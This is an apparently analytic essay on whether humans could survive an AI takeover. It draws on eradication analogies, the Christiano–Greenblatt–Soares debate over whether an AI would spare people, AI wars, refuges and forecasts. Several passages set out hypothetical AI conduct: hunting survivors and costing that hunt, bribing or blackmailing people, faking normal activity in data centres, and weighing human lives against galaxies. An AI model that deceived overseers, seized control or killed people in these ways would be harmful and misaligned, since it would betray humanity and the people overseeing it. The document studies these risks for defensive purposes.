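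Coyotes have spread despite people's attempts to wipe them out. Their range has grown greatly since 1900, while most other North American mammals declined, as Hody and Kays (2018) found in *Mapping the expansion of coyotes (Canis latrans) across North and Central America*. Before then, they lived in the west and centre of the continent. They now occupy every continental US state and Canadian province, according to *High genomic diversity and candidate genes under selection associated with range expansion*. They are also moving south through Central America, and *Coyote Range Expansion in the Human‐Modified Tropics of Mesoamerica* reports that they are found there more often in landscapes that people have altered.

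Coyotes have survived campaigns to exterminate them partly because they eat almost anything, from mice to rubbish, and find plenty of food on farms and in suburbs. People also killed most of the wolves that competed with them, and a similar campaign had cleared wolves from nearly all of the western United States by about 1930. Wolves depend on large prey, and usually only one pair in a pack breeds, so hunters could kill them faster than they reproduced.

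If every pair of coyotes raised six pups a year and nothing else killed any, the population would quadruple annually, and hunters would have to kill three-quarters of it each year to keep it level. Natural deaths lower that figure, but it stays high. People can live in as many places as coyotes can, but they replace their dead about as slowly as elephants do. The fastest-growing human populations have grown by about 4 percent a year, so killing slightly less than 4 percent of people annually would stop even that growth.

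### Islands and continents

Hunters who clear a valley of coyotes leave good land empty, and young coyotes from the next valley move in. The sea prevents this on an island. Martin and Richardson could spread the clearing of rats from South Georgia over several years only because glaciers that ended in the sea divided the island into separate zones. Without the glaciers, rats from untreated land would have returned to the cleared areas.

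People live only on Earth, so if an AI cleared all of it, nobody would arrive from elsewhere to start again. People could resettle cleared areas, as coyotes do, only while the AI was working through the world region by region or ignoring most of it.

The campaigns also had different goals. On South Georgia, a single surviving pregnant rat would have meant failure, whereas Wildlife Services can succeed by keeping coyotes away from sheep. Coyotes have survived a long effort to limit their numbers, but this is weak evidence that they could survive an effort to find every one.

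### How an AI differs from a hunter

An AI might search much better than human hunters, who themselves improved quickly. If clearing all of Earth's 13 billion hectares of ice-free land cost as much per hectare as clearing Isabela, the total would be about $117 billion, or roughly two weeks of the world's military spending. At South Georgia's £92 per hectare, it would be about £1.2 trillion, a little over half a year's worth (own arithmetic). Cities, forests and armed people would make the work far more expensive than shooting goats on Isabela's open lava. Still, an AI that controlled the world's industry could afford many times these sums, so survivors would not be too expensive to find just because they were few and far away.

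People can also reason about whoever is hunting them, so unlike the goats, they could work out that the newcomer with the collar was leading the helicopter to them. A village might turn strangers away, throw out its phones and cook without visible smoke. Refusing all contact would cause other problems, because small groups need marriage partners from outside and help after a bad harvest. The need for company would put people at risk of being found, as it did the goats.

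Wildlife Services kills coyotes to protect sheep, but it would not limit itself to that if coyotes could build a rival to the US government. The coyote's survival is therefore little evidence of what an AI would do if it feared survivors. It is a much better guide to an AI that found people a minor nuisance, because the resources needed for each extra killing would matter to such an AI, as would those needed to guard people instead.

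### What the choice of comparison does to the answer

Freitas-Groff tried to estimate probabilities from this record. His method, reference-class forecasting, puts a new event in a group of past events and starts from how often the outcome occurred in that group. The arrival of superhuman AI might belong with arrivals of much more intelligent species or of invasive ones. Even within these two groups, the estimates vary enormously.

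| Comparison | Share of species lost |
|---|---|
| Megafauna after people arrived, counting genera (groups of related species) | 67% |
| Megafauna after people arrived, counting species | 50% |
| All mammals, projected over the next 100 years | 16% |
| Megafauna, averaged over the eight living species of great ape | 6% |
| Island birds, per mammal predator introduced | 0.6% |
| Megafauna, averaged over 450 primate species | 0.1% |
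| Island birds, per mammal plant-eater introduced | 0% |

Freitas-Groff gets the averages over apes and primates by dividing the human figure by the number of species, because other apes are intelligent too and, as far as he knows, none of them has caused extinctions. He cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. But the division treats gorillas as equally good evidence about superintelligence as humans. People wiped out other species with weapons, fire and knowledge passed down through generations, and a superintelligence would have equivalents of all of these. The undivided figures therefore look more relevant, though Freitas-Groff is right that they come from a single species.

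Freitas-Groff also considered earlier inventions, known extinction threats such as asteroids, and faulty products. Depending on how he combined all the comparisons, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He estimated that AI would control 5 to 60 percent of humanity's present resources. Only the comparison with megafauna put the chance of extinction in the middle or upper double digits, in percentage terms. Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep offering comparisons that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on.

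These figures cover whole groups of species and don't separate out the adaptable ones. There are almost no known cases of people wiping out a species that eats almost anything, lives on several continents and breeds quickly, as brown rats and house mice do. People have a similarly broad diet and range, but they breed as slowly as many of the animals that died out. A forecaster who groups people with rats would therefore give survivors better odds than one who groups them with mammoths.

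## An AI that would spare people if it cost almost nothing

Survivors of a takeover might last for the same reason as the remaining horses if the AI cared about them slightly. Even a faint wish that people go on living could be enough if sparing them took almost none of the AI's resources. We can roughly estimate the resources needed, but it is much harder to say whether an AI would have that wish, and most of the disagreement is about this.

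### What sparing people would cost

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, and he thought that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by "more like a month than a year". In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt similarly thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually reach.

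Cosmology explains why a whole month costs so little (own arithmetic). Because the universe is expanding, a spacecraft that left today could never get further than about 16 billion light years, and that limit shrinks by about one light year for every year of delay. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay puts out of reach roughly

3 × (1 / 16 billion) ≈ 1.9 × 10^-10

of the reachable galaxies, or one in 5 billion. A month loses one in 64 billion. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a common estimate, the AI gives up nearly four of them for a year's delay and a third of one for a month's.

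The AI would give up far less by leaving sunlight for people than by accepting a delay, because Earth needs only a tiny fraction of one star's output and the AI could eventually have around 10^21 stars. Greenblatt thinks it could give people an entire star after a few decades using much less than 10^-20 of all galactic resources.

To keep the delay short, he imagines the AI expanding at full speed until it has enough factories to build shelters, then moving people into them and finishing its expansion afterwards. It would slow down if the environment threatened to kill people on the way. Leaving Earth intact and growing in space would take longer, but he still expects a delay of under three years and probably under one.

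### Where a slight wish might come from

Christiano argues that preferences form messily, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all.

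Somebody else, such as aliens the AI met, might also offer it something in return for sparing people. Greenblatt includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same. In a related example from Christiano, humans elsewhere in a very large universe who had kept control of their own AIs could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believed it had won, and reward it if it was kind. A victorious AI that took this seriously would have to consider whether it was in such a simulation.

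Greenblatt guessed that 60 percent of his optimism came from trade and 40 percent from the AI's own preferences. The trade argument works only if some beings care about human survival and the AI responds to offers it can only infer. Soares has said that one version of this reasoning looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he examined it closely.

### When a slight wish would not be enough

Impatience is one of three things Greenblatt says could defeat an AI's wish to spare people. Sparing them is a tiny loss only for an AI that values a galaxy reached in a billion years as much as one reached tomorrow. He sees danger once a month's delay would make the AI lose more than a millionth of what it values, which corresponds to discounting the future by only about 0.001 percent a year. An AI that discounted at 5 percent a year, as an investor might, would lose about 0.4 percent by waiting a month, more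 than 200 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI.

His answer is that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they would care less about distant rewards and be readier to accept a deal. That holds for extremely impatient AIs. But at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a takeover lasting two years would reduce the value of what the AI hoped to gain by only about a tenth. Across a wide range of discount rates, an AI would be patient enough to take over but too impatient to wait a month to spare people.

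Competition could also make an AI give up more to spare people. If several AIs were racing to industrialise and could not agree to slow down, an AI that stopped to build shelters might lose a large part of its final share to the others, even if the delay were only the month that Greenblatt describes.

The remaining problem is neglect. An AI might sincerely want people to live but never act on it. Human organisations are nearly always bad at small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt thinks an AI running an enormous building programme could do better, and calls neglect plausible but unlikely.

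He guessed that the wish was about 85 percent likely to exist and about 20 percent likely to fail for one of these reasons, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that it exists and is enough. He has since become a little less optimistic.

### Whether an AI would care even a little

Soares doubts the 85 percent. He thinks making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely, because the concern would have to last after the AI had become far more capable and had thought its goals through. It would also have to stay attached to actual people. Someone preserving a wilderness might still change it deeply, for instance to stop its animals from suffering. An AI that set out to preserve humanity might likewise end up with a facsimile it liked better, and Soares does not count that as sparing anyone.

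The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies grants part of Christiano's case. People do care a tiny amount about all sorts of things they come across, and the idea of free people getting what they want appears fairly often in the text AIs learn from. But Yudkowsky and Soares mostly guess that an AI won't acquire a preference for something just because its training text mentions it.

Christiano replied to Soares elsewhere that this makes kindness sound harder to achieve than it is. If people tried to help a weaker species and its members hated the help, most people would try something else. They would not need a perfect theory of that species' interests to avoid murdering it. He also pointed out that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone can examine, devote far more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures, so anyone confident that AIs would devote less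 than a trillionth needs a strong reason. Soares still thought that most ways of caring about weak creatures would end badly for people, but the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive and warp them rather than kill them.

Human behavior is weak evidence for either side because it comes from a single species. People have set aside nature reserves and also bred billions of animals for slaughter, so the same species can show animals a little kindness and do them a great deal of harm.

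In 2024 Yudkowsky attacked a cruder argument, that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight because the solar system has so much to spare. He compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. That is the same share of Arnault's $170 billion as Earth's share of the sun's light, about 4.5 ten-billionths, but nobody expects him to hand it over. People couldn't count on buying the sunlight either. Economists can show that two countries both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this result assumes that both go on existing. It doesn't show that the stronger country gains more by trading with the weaker one than by taking its land. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to want even Earth's small share of the light, because companies keep training their systems to be tenacious and would replace one that was content with a little.

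This refutes the argument from size, which Greenblatt doesn't use. Yudkowsky himself noted that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one. A superintelligence could just as easily spare Earth if it wanted to, so the dispute is still about whether it would want to.

### A slight preference or a slight share

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes objected that caring slightly about people doesn't mean setting aside a small share of resources for them. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it to an otherwise identical one without them, and still choose to have a third of a galaxy over keeping everyone on Earth.

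The objection separates two kinds of AI. Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing people, and *N* the number of galaxies it could reach. An AI that weighs people against galaxies, and values humanity's survival as much as *v* galaxies, spares people only if

*v* > *c* × *N*

An AI with a budget for people, which will spend up to a share *f* of whatever it has, spares them if

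*f* > *c*

A tiny *c* is good news under the second rule. Under the first it is multiplied by 20 billion.

Greenblatt replied that he had meant a budget all along. He agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare people just because they were already using some of it. But he doubted that AIs must be like that, because people aren't. He wrote that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

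Other commenters thought the comparison with people was the weak point. One considered it a human failure to grasp large numbers, which a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Another estimated that keeping one person in minimal comfort takes about eight tonnes of matter, which could instead be turned into a computer that did more in one second than all of today's computers could do in 3 billion years. Greenblatt replied by asking whether people would do anything as bad as killing to aliens that did not want to become computers.

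His clarification answers the objection, but it narrows his claim. A tiny amount of care is enough only if it takes the form of a budget, and only if that budget isn't split among a vast number of other things the AI cares about just as much. The 85 percent therefore has to account for whether an AI would have this particular kind of motive, and the evidence for that is mostly that humans sometimes have it.

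### How adaptability lowers the price

If an AI would set aside some resources for people, it matters how little they need to live. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, which would take more than running scanned minds. A scanned mind, or upload, is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a person's brain. He estimates that a preserved Earth would take probably under a billionth of the AI's resources, and scanned minds perhaps a trillionth. The table uses the arithmetic above to convert between delays and shares of resources. It uses a delay of a year for the first row and a month for the second, the high end of what he thinks probable, and calculates the last row's delay from his estimated share.

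| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with its oceans and wildlife | 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| Living people in shelters | 1 month | 1 in 64 billion |
| Scanned minds only | 2 days | 1 in 1 trillion |

The gap between the last two rows may be smaller than it looks. Greenblatt later wrote that the delays seemed comparable, because the AI would have to round people up in either case.

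Human adaptability makes the middle row possible. People can live without forests, seasons or open sky if they have air, water, warmth and about 100 watts of food each. Food for everyone alive comes to some 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Whales could not live that way. One commenter pointed out that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people would have to give up much more. The amount would be close to what preserving the Earth would take, however little people could live on.

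The ability to hold out for a while could cut the delay as well. Suppose that shelters for everyone use up a fraction *q* of the AI's industry at the time it builds them, and that the industry doubles every *T* months. Growing back the lost capacity takes

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *q*)) months

If the industry doubles monthly and the shelters take half of it, the delay is one month. If people can survive on the damaged surface until the industry is ten times larger, the same shelters take only 5 percent of it, and the delay falls to a little over two days. The AI's loss then falls to about one part in 860 billion, roughly the same as from scanning everybody. These inputs are invented, but each further doubling that people can survive roughly halves the loss from rescuing them. With an indifferent AI, people still died after the extra 3.3 doublings, but if an AI would accept a small loss to spare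 them, those doublings could be enough for them to last until rescue required no more than that.

Reducing the share of resources an AI must give up to spare people changes its decision only if the most it would give up lies between the old share and the new one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this limit is equally likely to fall in any of the twelve powers of ten between 10^-15 and 10^-3. Reducing the required share from one in 64 billion to one in 860 billion would then raise the chance that people are spared from about 65 percent to about 74 percent. The reduction would not sway an AI that is unwilling to give up anything for people. Nor would it sway most AIs that weigh people against galaxies, because even a two-day delay loses those AIs the equivalent of 2 billion stars.

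Existing food plants and shelters would save the AI some of the work of keeping people alive. But they might also be the well-equipped refuges that it had most reason to disarm, and making people harmless would take resources beyond those needed to keep them alive.

An AI might have a practical reason to keep people alive. *epistle to the successor*, a letter addressed to a future AI, argues that an AI could destroy the ecosystem people live in and perhaps resurrect it later, but that this would probably take a lot of resources. Preserving the ecosystem might take fewer, and resurrected people would be much less inclined to trust the AI. This reasoning is strongest for an AI that expects to want living people again. One that only wanted something to study or sell could store scans. A commenter argued that scans would appeal to the widest range of alien buyers, since the AI could rebuild the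 solar system for any customer who insisted on the original. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to treat people in a way those people considered about as bad as death.

### Life in a shelter, or as a scan

People in shelters on a ruined Earth would depend on the AI's machines for air, cooling and food, and nobody could leave. The AI could decide how much room there was, and so how many children people could have. Conditions might improve greatly if it later gave people a star of their own, but they could not make it do so.

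Yudkowsky and Soares do not think anybody should take comfort in the possibility that an AI would spare people. In "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare relying on it to drinking poison in the hope that a brilliant doctor will find a cure that merely leaves you paralysed from the neck down.

People disagree about whether a scanned person has survived. Greenblatt counts scanning as death if the person did not agree to it and would not accept it on reflection. He treats rewiring someone's brain into a very different person's the same way. He also counts it as death if the scan is never run, though he expects an AI that had made scans to run them if it had any motive to, because running them would take so few resources.

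Consent is hard to judge when the AI controls the choices. One commenter imagined an AI that let people choose between dying, living a limited life and being scanned into a life a thousand times richer. Most would choose the scan, but the commenter thought this was ambiguous consent at best and that many people would regard the result as closer to death than survival. Another pointed out that many religious people would rather die an ordinary death than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo.

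Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He still says that humanity would die, because every future he finds plausible after such a takeover involves something he would call death. He and Greenblatt could therefore agree about what happened and disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct.

Greenblatt says that counting unwanted scans as deaths makes little difference to his estimates. He expects that an AI kind enough to preserve people at all would respect a refusal to be scanned, since keeping bodies alive would take only slightly more resources. This matters a great deal for adaptability, because being hardy would give people no advantage if they were scanned. A scanned mind needs no food, air or shelter, and a hardy person's would be no easier to store than anyone else's.

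## Takeovers that fail, and wars between AIs

An AI that wins a takeover can still act against any survivors, but many disasters involving AI could end differently. An AI might attack and lose, wreck the industry that keeps it running, or fight another AI until neither could do much. If no AI can act afterwards, *r*, the chance that an AI removes the survivors, falls to zero. The chance of survival is then just *s*, so any increase in *s* from food, shelter and dispersal raises the chance of survival by the same amount.

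### Attacks that people stop

On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky described how an AI revolt could fail. He assumed several hundred million copies of AIs with roughly human ability. People who realised that the AIs meant to defeat them could bomb or switch off the few places that held most of the servers, so the AIs would want a headquarters first. They might bribe or blackmail people into renting property for them, or work inside a company's own data centre while faking normal activity. They would mostly behave until they could do enough damage that governments might hesitate to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries.

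By this reasoning, the most likely failures come from AIs that move before they have a secure base, because someone has found them out or because they misjudge their strength. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to escape human control. They also could not reliably copy themselves to new hardware, partly because they failed cloud providers' identity checks. But the length of tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such findings go out of date quickly.

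A failed attack could still kill a lot of people. Redwood Research thinks this is more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because one of them is then more likely to benefit from mass death, for instance through a pandemic. It also thinks that measures which don't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce these deaths. A virus would keep spreading after engineers switched off the AI that designed it, but nobody would be redesigning it to get around quarantines.

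Switching off an AI could also do serious damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to disable an AI and still find it hard to do so if finance, medicine, logistics or power supplies rely on it. Independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills, and rehearsed changeovers would make a shutdown easier. This kind of adaptability matters long before anyone needs a bunker. A hospital that can run on paper for a month saves patients during a shutdown and makes officials more willing to order one while it can still work.

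### How long AIs would need people

An AI can kill everyone and keep running only if it doesn't need human workers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, calls this self-sufficiency. In January 2026 she defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as one that, together with its chips, factories, power plants and robots, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every person died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would be "taking themselves down with us". She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

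The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has reported on robots and self-driving cars, disagreed. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his median guess was 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance within 20. He recalled visiting a company whose delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere but still weren't six years later. Robot hands are much worse than human ones, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is not worth having. He expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable machines.

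If manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year (own arithmetic), which is between the two forecasts. This assumes that the robots are good enough to use, which Cotra and Lee disagree about. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do, and software might improve quickly.

Lee also worried about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AIs to do those jobs, because automating them is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thought AIs might bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that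 copy themselves.

The number of people an AI needs would probably shrink gradually. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She can imagine a stage at which thousands would be enough, but Lee can't, because the remaining jobs would be scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 percent of work that robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Lee thinks an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise describes a scenario in which AIs design robots and manage the people who build them, until the industry can grow without human labour.

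*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* estimates that the whole process might be much faster, taking about a year. Robots would build more robots, and chip factories would be the main difficulty. But the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of today's world economy, which could be hard to hide.

Cotra later split the transition into stages in another Planned Obsolescence post. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all without people, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Killing the workforce would be ruinous for an AI before adequacy. It would reduce the AI's output between adequacy and supremacy, but not after supremacy.

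People could lose control well before any of this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction 10 to 20 years away. On his figures, people might live for five to 19 years under AIs they could no longer stop but that still needed them.

### Killing people too early

If an AI killed everyone in a society like today's, it would probably destroy itself as well, according to the research group AI Impacts. Power stations need people to run them and to make spare parts. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. An AI could rehearse these jobs beforehand, but people would notice it running its own chip factory far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.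 It could also persuade or force skilled workers to help, though it would need a great many of them, in many countries.

One reader objected that the group had not tried to solve the problem as a clever AI would, and so had missed obvious ways to reduce each difficulty. In an online argument on the same question, one participant imagined a single human-level AI on a chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It would run another copy of itself on each chip and panel it salvaged, and would never need the power grid. His opponent expected the grid to fail within days, and doubted that an AI could start so small, because the first powerful AIs would need far more computing power.

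The solar-powered AI would depend on a stock of chips that nobody was replenishing. It might make them last longer by keeping most of them switched off, but eventually it would have to make new ones. Whether two robots could build up a chip industry before the old chips failed depends on the same unknowns that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

This matters only if an AI kills most people and leaves some alive. If a virus killed 99.9 percent of humanity, about eight million people would remain. Cotra thinks today's AIs need tens of millions, so by that estimate eight million would be too few even if every survivor obeyed and lived in the right place. A smaller population of AIs could manage with fewer workers, but it would still need mines, power stations and chip factories. The AI would have a strong reason to capture survivors, such as engineers in a bunker, and put them to work rather than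 kill them.

Time would favour the survivors in this situation, because more of the AI's power lines, vehicles and chips would fail each month, leaving it with less to search with. A group that could feed itself for ten years might outlast the AI, though if the AI's industry were growing, those ten years would only delay the group's death.

A careful AI would wait to attack until it no longer needed people, but one that overestimated its skills, expected to be replaced soon or didn't care what happened afterwards might not wait. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide, so the prospect of its own destruction will not always deter an intelligent attacker.

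### AIs at war

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. An AI at peace could delay briefly to spare people and lose almost nothing, but the same delay might make an AI at war lose the war.

Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, shows how large the effect can be. When two armies with equally good weapons fire at each other until one is gone, the winner is left with

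√(*A*² − *B*²)

machines, where *A* and *B* are the numbers the two sides started with. If industry doubles every month, an AI that is two days ahead has about 5 percent more machines than its rival. It destroys the rival completely and keeps about 30 percent of its own force. An AI that stopped for a month to build shelters would face twice as many machines as it had, and the rival would win with 87 percent of its force intact (own arithmetic). Real wars are less tidy, and defenders usually have an advantage that the formula ignores. Still, an AI that would gladly give up a trillionth of its resources to spare people might give up nothing for them during a war.

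People would die because the fighting AIs took their land and power, or poisoned the places where they lived. If the war came before the AIs were self-sufficient, each would have to protect its own human workers, but killing the other side's workers would be an easy way to stop the other side's factories. A remote fishing village would be safer, because neither AI would have many drones to spare for finding it.

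How the war ended would matter more to that village than how long it lasted. If both AIs lost their factories, survivors would be left on a damaged planet, but no AI would be hunting them. If one AI won, the villagers would face a single powerful AI that had seen what a rival can do and might be more inclined to prevent another. If the AIs agreed to divide the world, industrial expansion would resume on both sides of the border. Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power would protect people, because AIs whose goals differ from humanity's could cooperate against it. He thinks the important factor is the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of people.

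### Three layers of defence

Refuges and emergency food belong to the last of three defences that Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone, or from leaving survivors who can never recover. The chance that a given hazard causes extinction is

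*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention, *g* is the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* is the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also sort hazards by how each one reaches the last people. A poison spread through the whole atmosphere is already everywhere, while a virus needs carriers to bring it to submarines, shelters and isolated peoples. Other disasters ruin the land people need, or destroy an ability, such as large-scale farming, without which people slowly die out. In the last group, "agency risk", someone is deliberately trying to reach everybody. The researchers note that such an attacker can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. Their example is an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives.

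This is why resilience works so differently against the two kinds of danger. A volcanic winter doesn't get worse when a village learns to grow seaweed, but an AI trying to kill everyone can find out about the seaweed and destroy it.

The report's earlier formula fits into theirs, because *e* is the chance that nobody survives, or 1 − *s* × (1 − *r*). As an invented example, suppose better refuges raise *s* from 0.90 to 0.95.

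| | Chance of extinction with *s* = 0.90 | Chance of extinction with *s* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is stopped or ruined (*r* = 0) | 10% | 5% |
| The AI stays free and hunts survivors (*r* = 0.9) | 91% | 90.5% |

The same refuges halve the danger in the upper row and barely change it in the lower one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending money where it can halve one of the three probabilities most often, and warn that a probability close to 100 percent is hard to halve. Against an AI that would hunt survivors, that advice favours prevention and response. They also suggest that permanently staffed underground refuges might help against deliberate attackers, though this seems more plausible against a human terrorist group than against a superintelligence.

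Stopping an AI late still has great value on this scheme. If people or a rival destroy the AI after it has released a virus and broken the power grid, survivors still have to cope with both, but the AI can no longer adjust its plans to counter them, so resilience becomes effective again.

### Refuges and food

According to Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. Many disasters don't meet these conditions because they are too small or too large. Beckstead puts runaway AI among the "overkill" disasters, along with alien invasion, because such powerful hostile forces would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors.

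A failed takeover would probably cause a food crisis or a collapse of society, the middle range of disasters in which Beckstead sees some use for refuges. Refuges would hold only a small share of the world's surviving food and skills, but they would keep a group isolated and well organised while everyone else was in chaos. Beckstead also thinks the world already has many unplanned refuges. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern industry, and nuclear submarines can stay underwater for over 90 days. Swiss public shelters hold about four and a half months of food. That would cover the first shock of a failed attack, but a group waiting for an AI's chips to wear out would have to grow its own food.

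*Islands as refuges for surviving* calls island refuges a "plan B" for when prevention fails. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, ranked island countries as refuges from extreme pandemics and put Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places would cope best with global catastrophes, also finds that Australia does well against the widest range of them. But it finds no place resilient against all of them, and even Australia would depend on continued trade. The review covers nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, solar storms and attacks on computers or power grids, but not an enemy that searches for survivors. Isolation is the feature that helps most often, but it would protect people from such an enemy only until the enemy searched where they lived.

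ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, plans for the loss of electricity and industry as well as sunlight. This makes its work more relevant to a failed takeover than to a successful one. Hacked power grids and a hurried shutdown of AI systems could leave farmers short of fertiliser, pesticides and diesel, even with normal sunlight. Local tools, seed stocks and a food-sharing plan could save enormous numbers of people, and no AI would be left to undo this work.

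*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, which ALLFED lists among its research, proposes refuges that need nothing from the surface, to protect people from both the catastrophe and dangerous human survivors. Such refuges could make food chemically and get rid of waste heat through pipes, groundwater or ice. This might hide them from a neighbouring gang, but an AI with satellites and seismic sensors would be harder to avoid, because the heat from a refuge's machinery has to go somewhere.

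### How few people could recover

In a paper that Beckstead quotes, Jason Matheny reports the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would greatly improve humanity's chances in a range of catastrophes. Matheny notes that the Americas and Polynesia each had fewer than 100 founders. At half a percent of growth a year, 100 people would take about 3,600 years to reach eight billion (own arithmetic).

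Numbers like these are for a population that can breed, but rebuilding would take much more. Hanson thinks 100 people could not support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. They might have to begin by hunting and gathering, so he suggests that a refuge include hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they use. Beckstead replies that if anyone survives a social collapse, many such people will probably survive without a refuge.

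The estimates assume that nobody interferes for a very long time. An AI that was still running could kill 100 people in one place with a single drone. If no AI was running, a band of hunter-gatherers would have the advantage that nobody in it could build another for thousands of years. But the band could be wiped out by an epidemic or two failed hunting seasons, which would do little harm to a population of millions.

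### When a second AI tries again

A smaller disaster may leave people in more danger from AI than a larger one. If a failed takeover killed a tenth of humanity, most of the chip factories, engineers and competing companies would still be there, and someone could build a second dangerous AI within a few years.

Suppose each takeover attempt has a 20 percent chance of succeeding (an invented number). People would have a 51 percent chance of getting through three attempts and an 11 percent chance of getting through ten. Food stocks and refuges would keep people alive between attempts, but they wouldn't make any attempt less likely to succeed. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, they would have about a 65 percent chance of getting through any number of attempts.

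People may or may not learn from a failed AI takeover. A failed attack would be far more convincing than any argument about the danger, and governments might respond by controlling chips and shutting down the most dangerous projects. They might also blame one careless company and hurry to build a stronger AI for protection. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation that avoids catastrophes or handles them well can better meet an extinction-level threat, because it has more resources and can coordinate better. For example, a country short of food and electricity would find it harder to inspect data centres.

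Adaptability can therefore lead to lasting survival after a failed takeover, but only if the survivors also stop building AIs that might try again, or learn to build ones that won't. Good food planning helps with this indirectly, because people who are not starving are more likely to keep their governments, and only those governments could enforce a ban on dangerous AI projects across a whole country.

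## What forecasters say about survivors

Several groups have estimated how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity and how likely it is to kill nearly everyone. Comparing the two estimates shows how likely forecasters think it is that such a catastrophe would leave survivors. Nobody can measure how likely an AI is to remove them.

### A tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 experts on the risks in question and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events in the next year or two. The participants argued in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Another asked for the chance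 that AI would cause extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance of catastrophe at 2.13 percent and of extinction at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put them at 12 percent and 3 percent.

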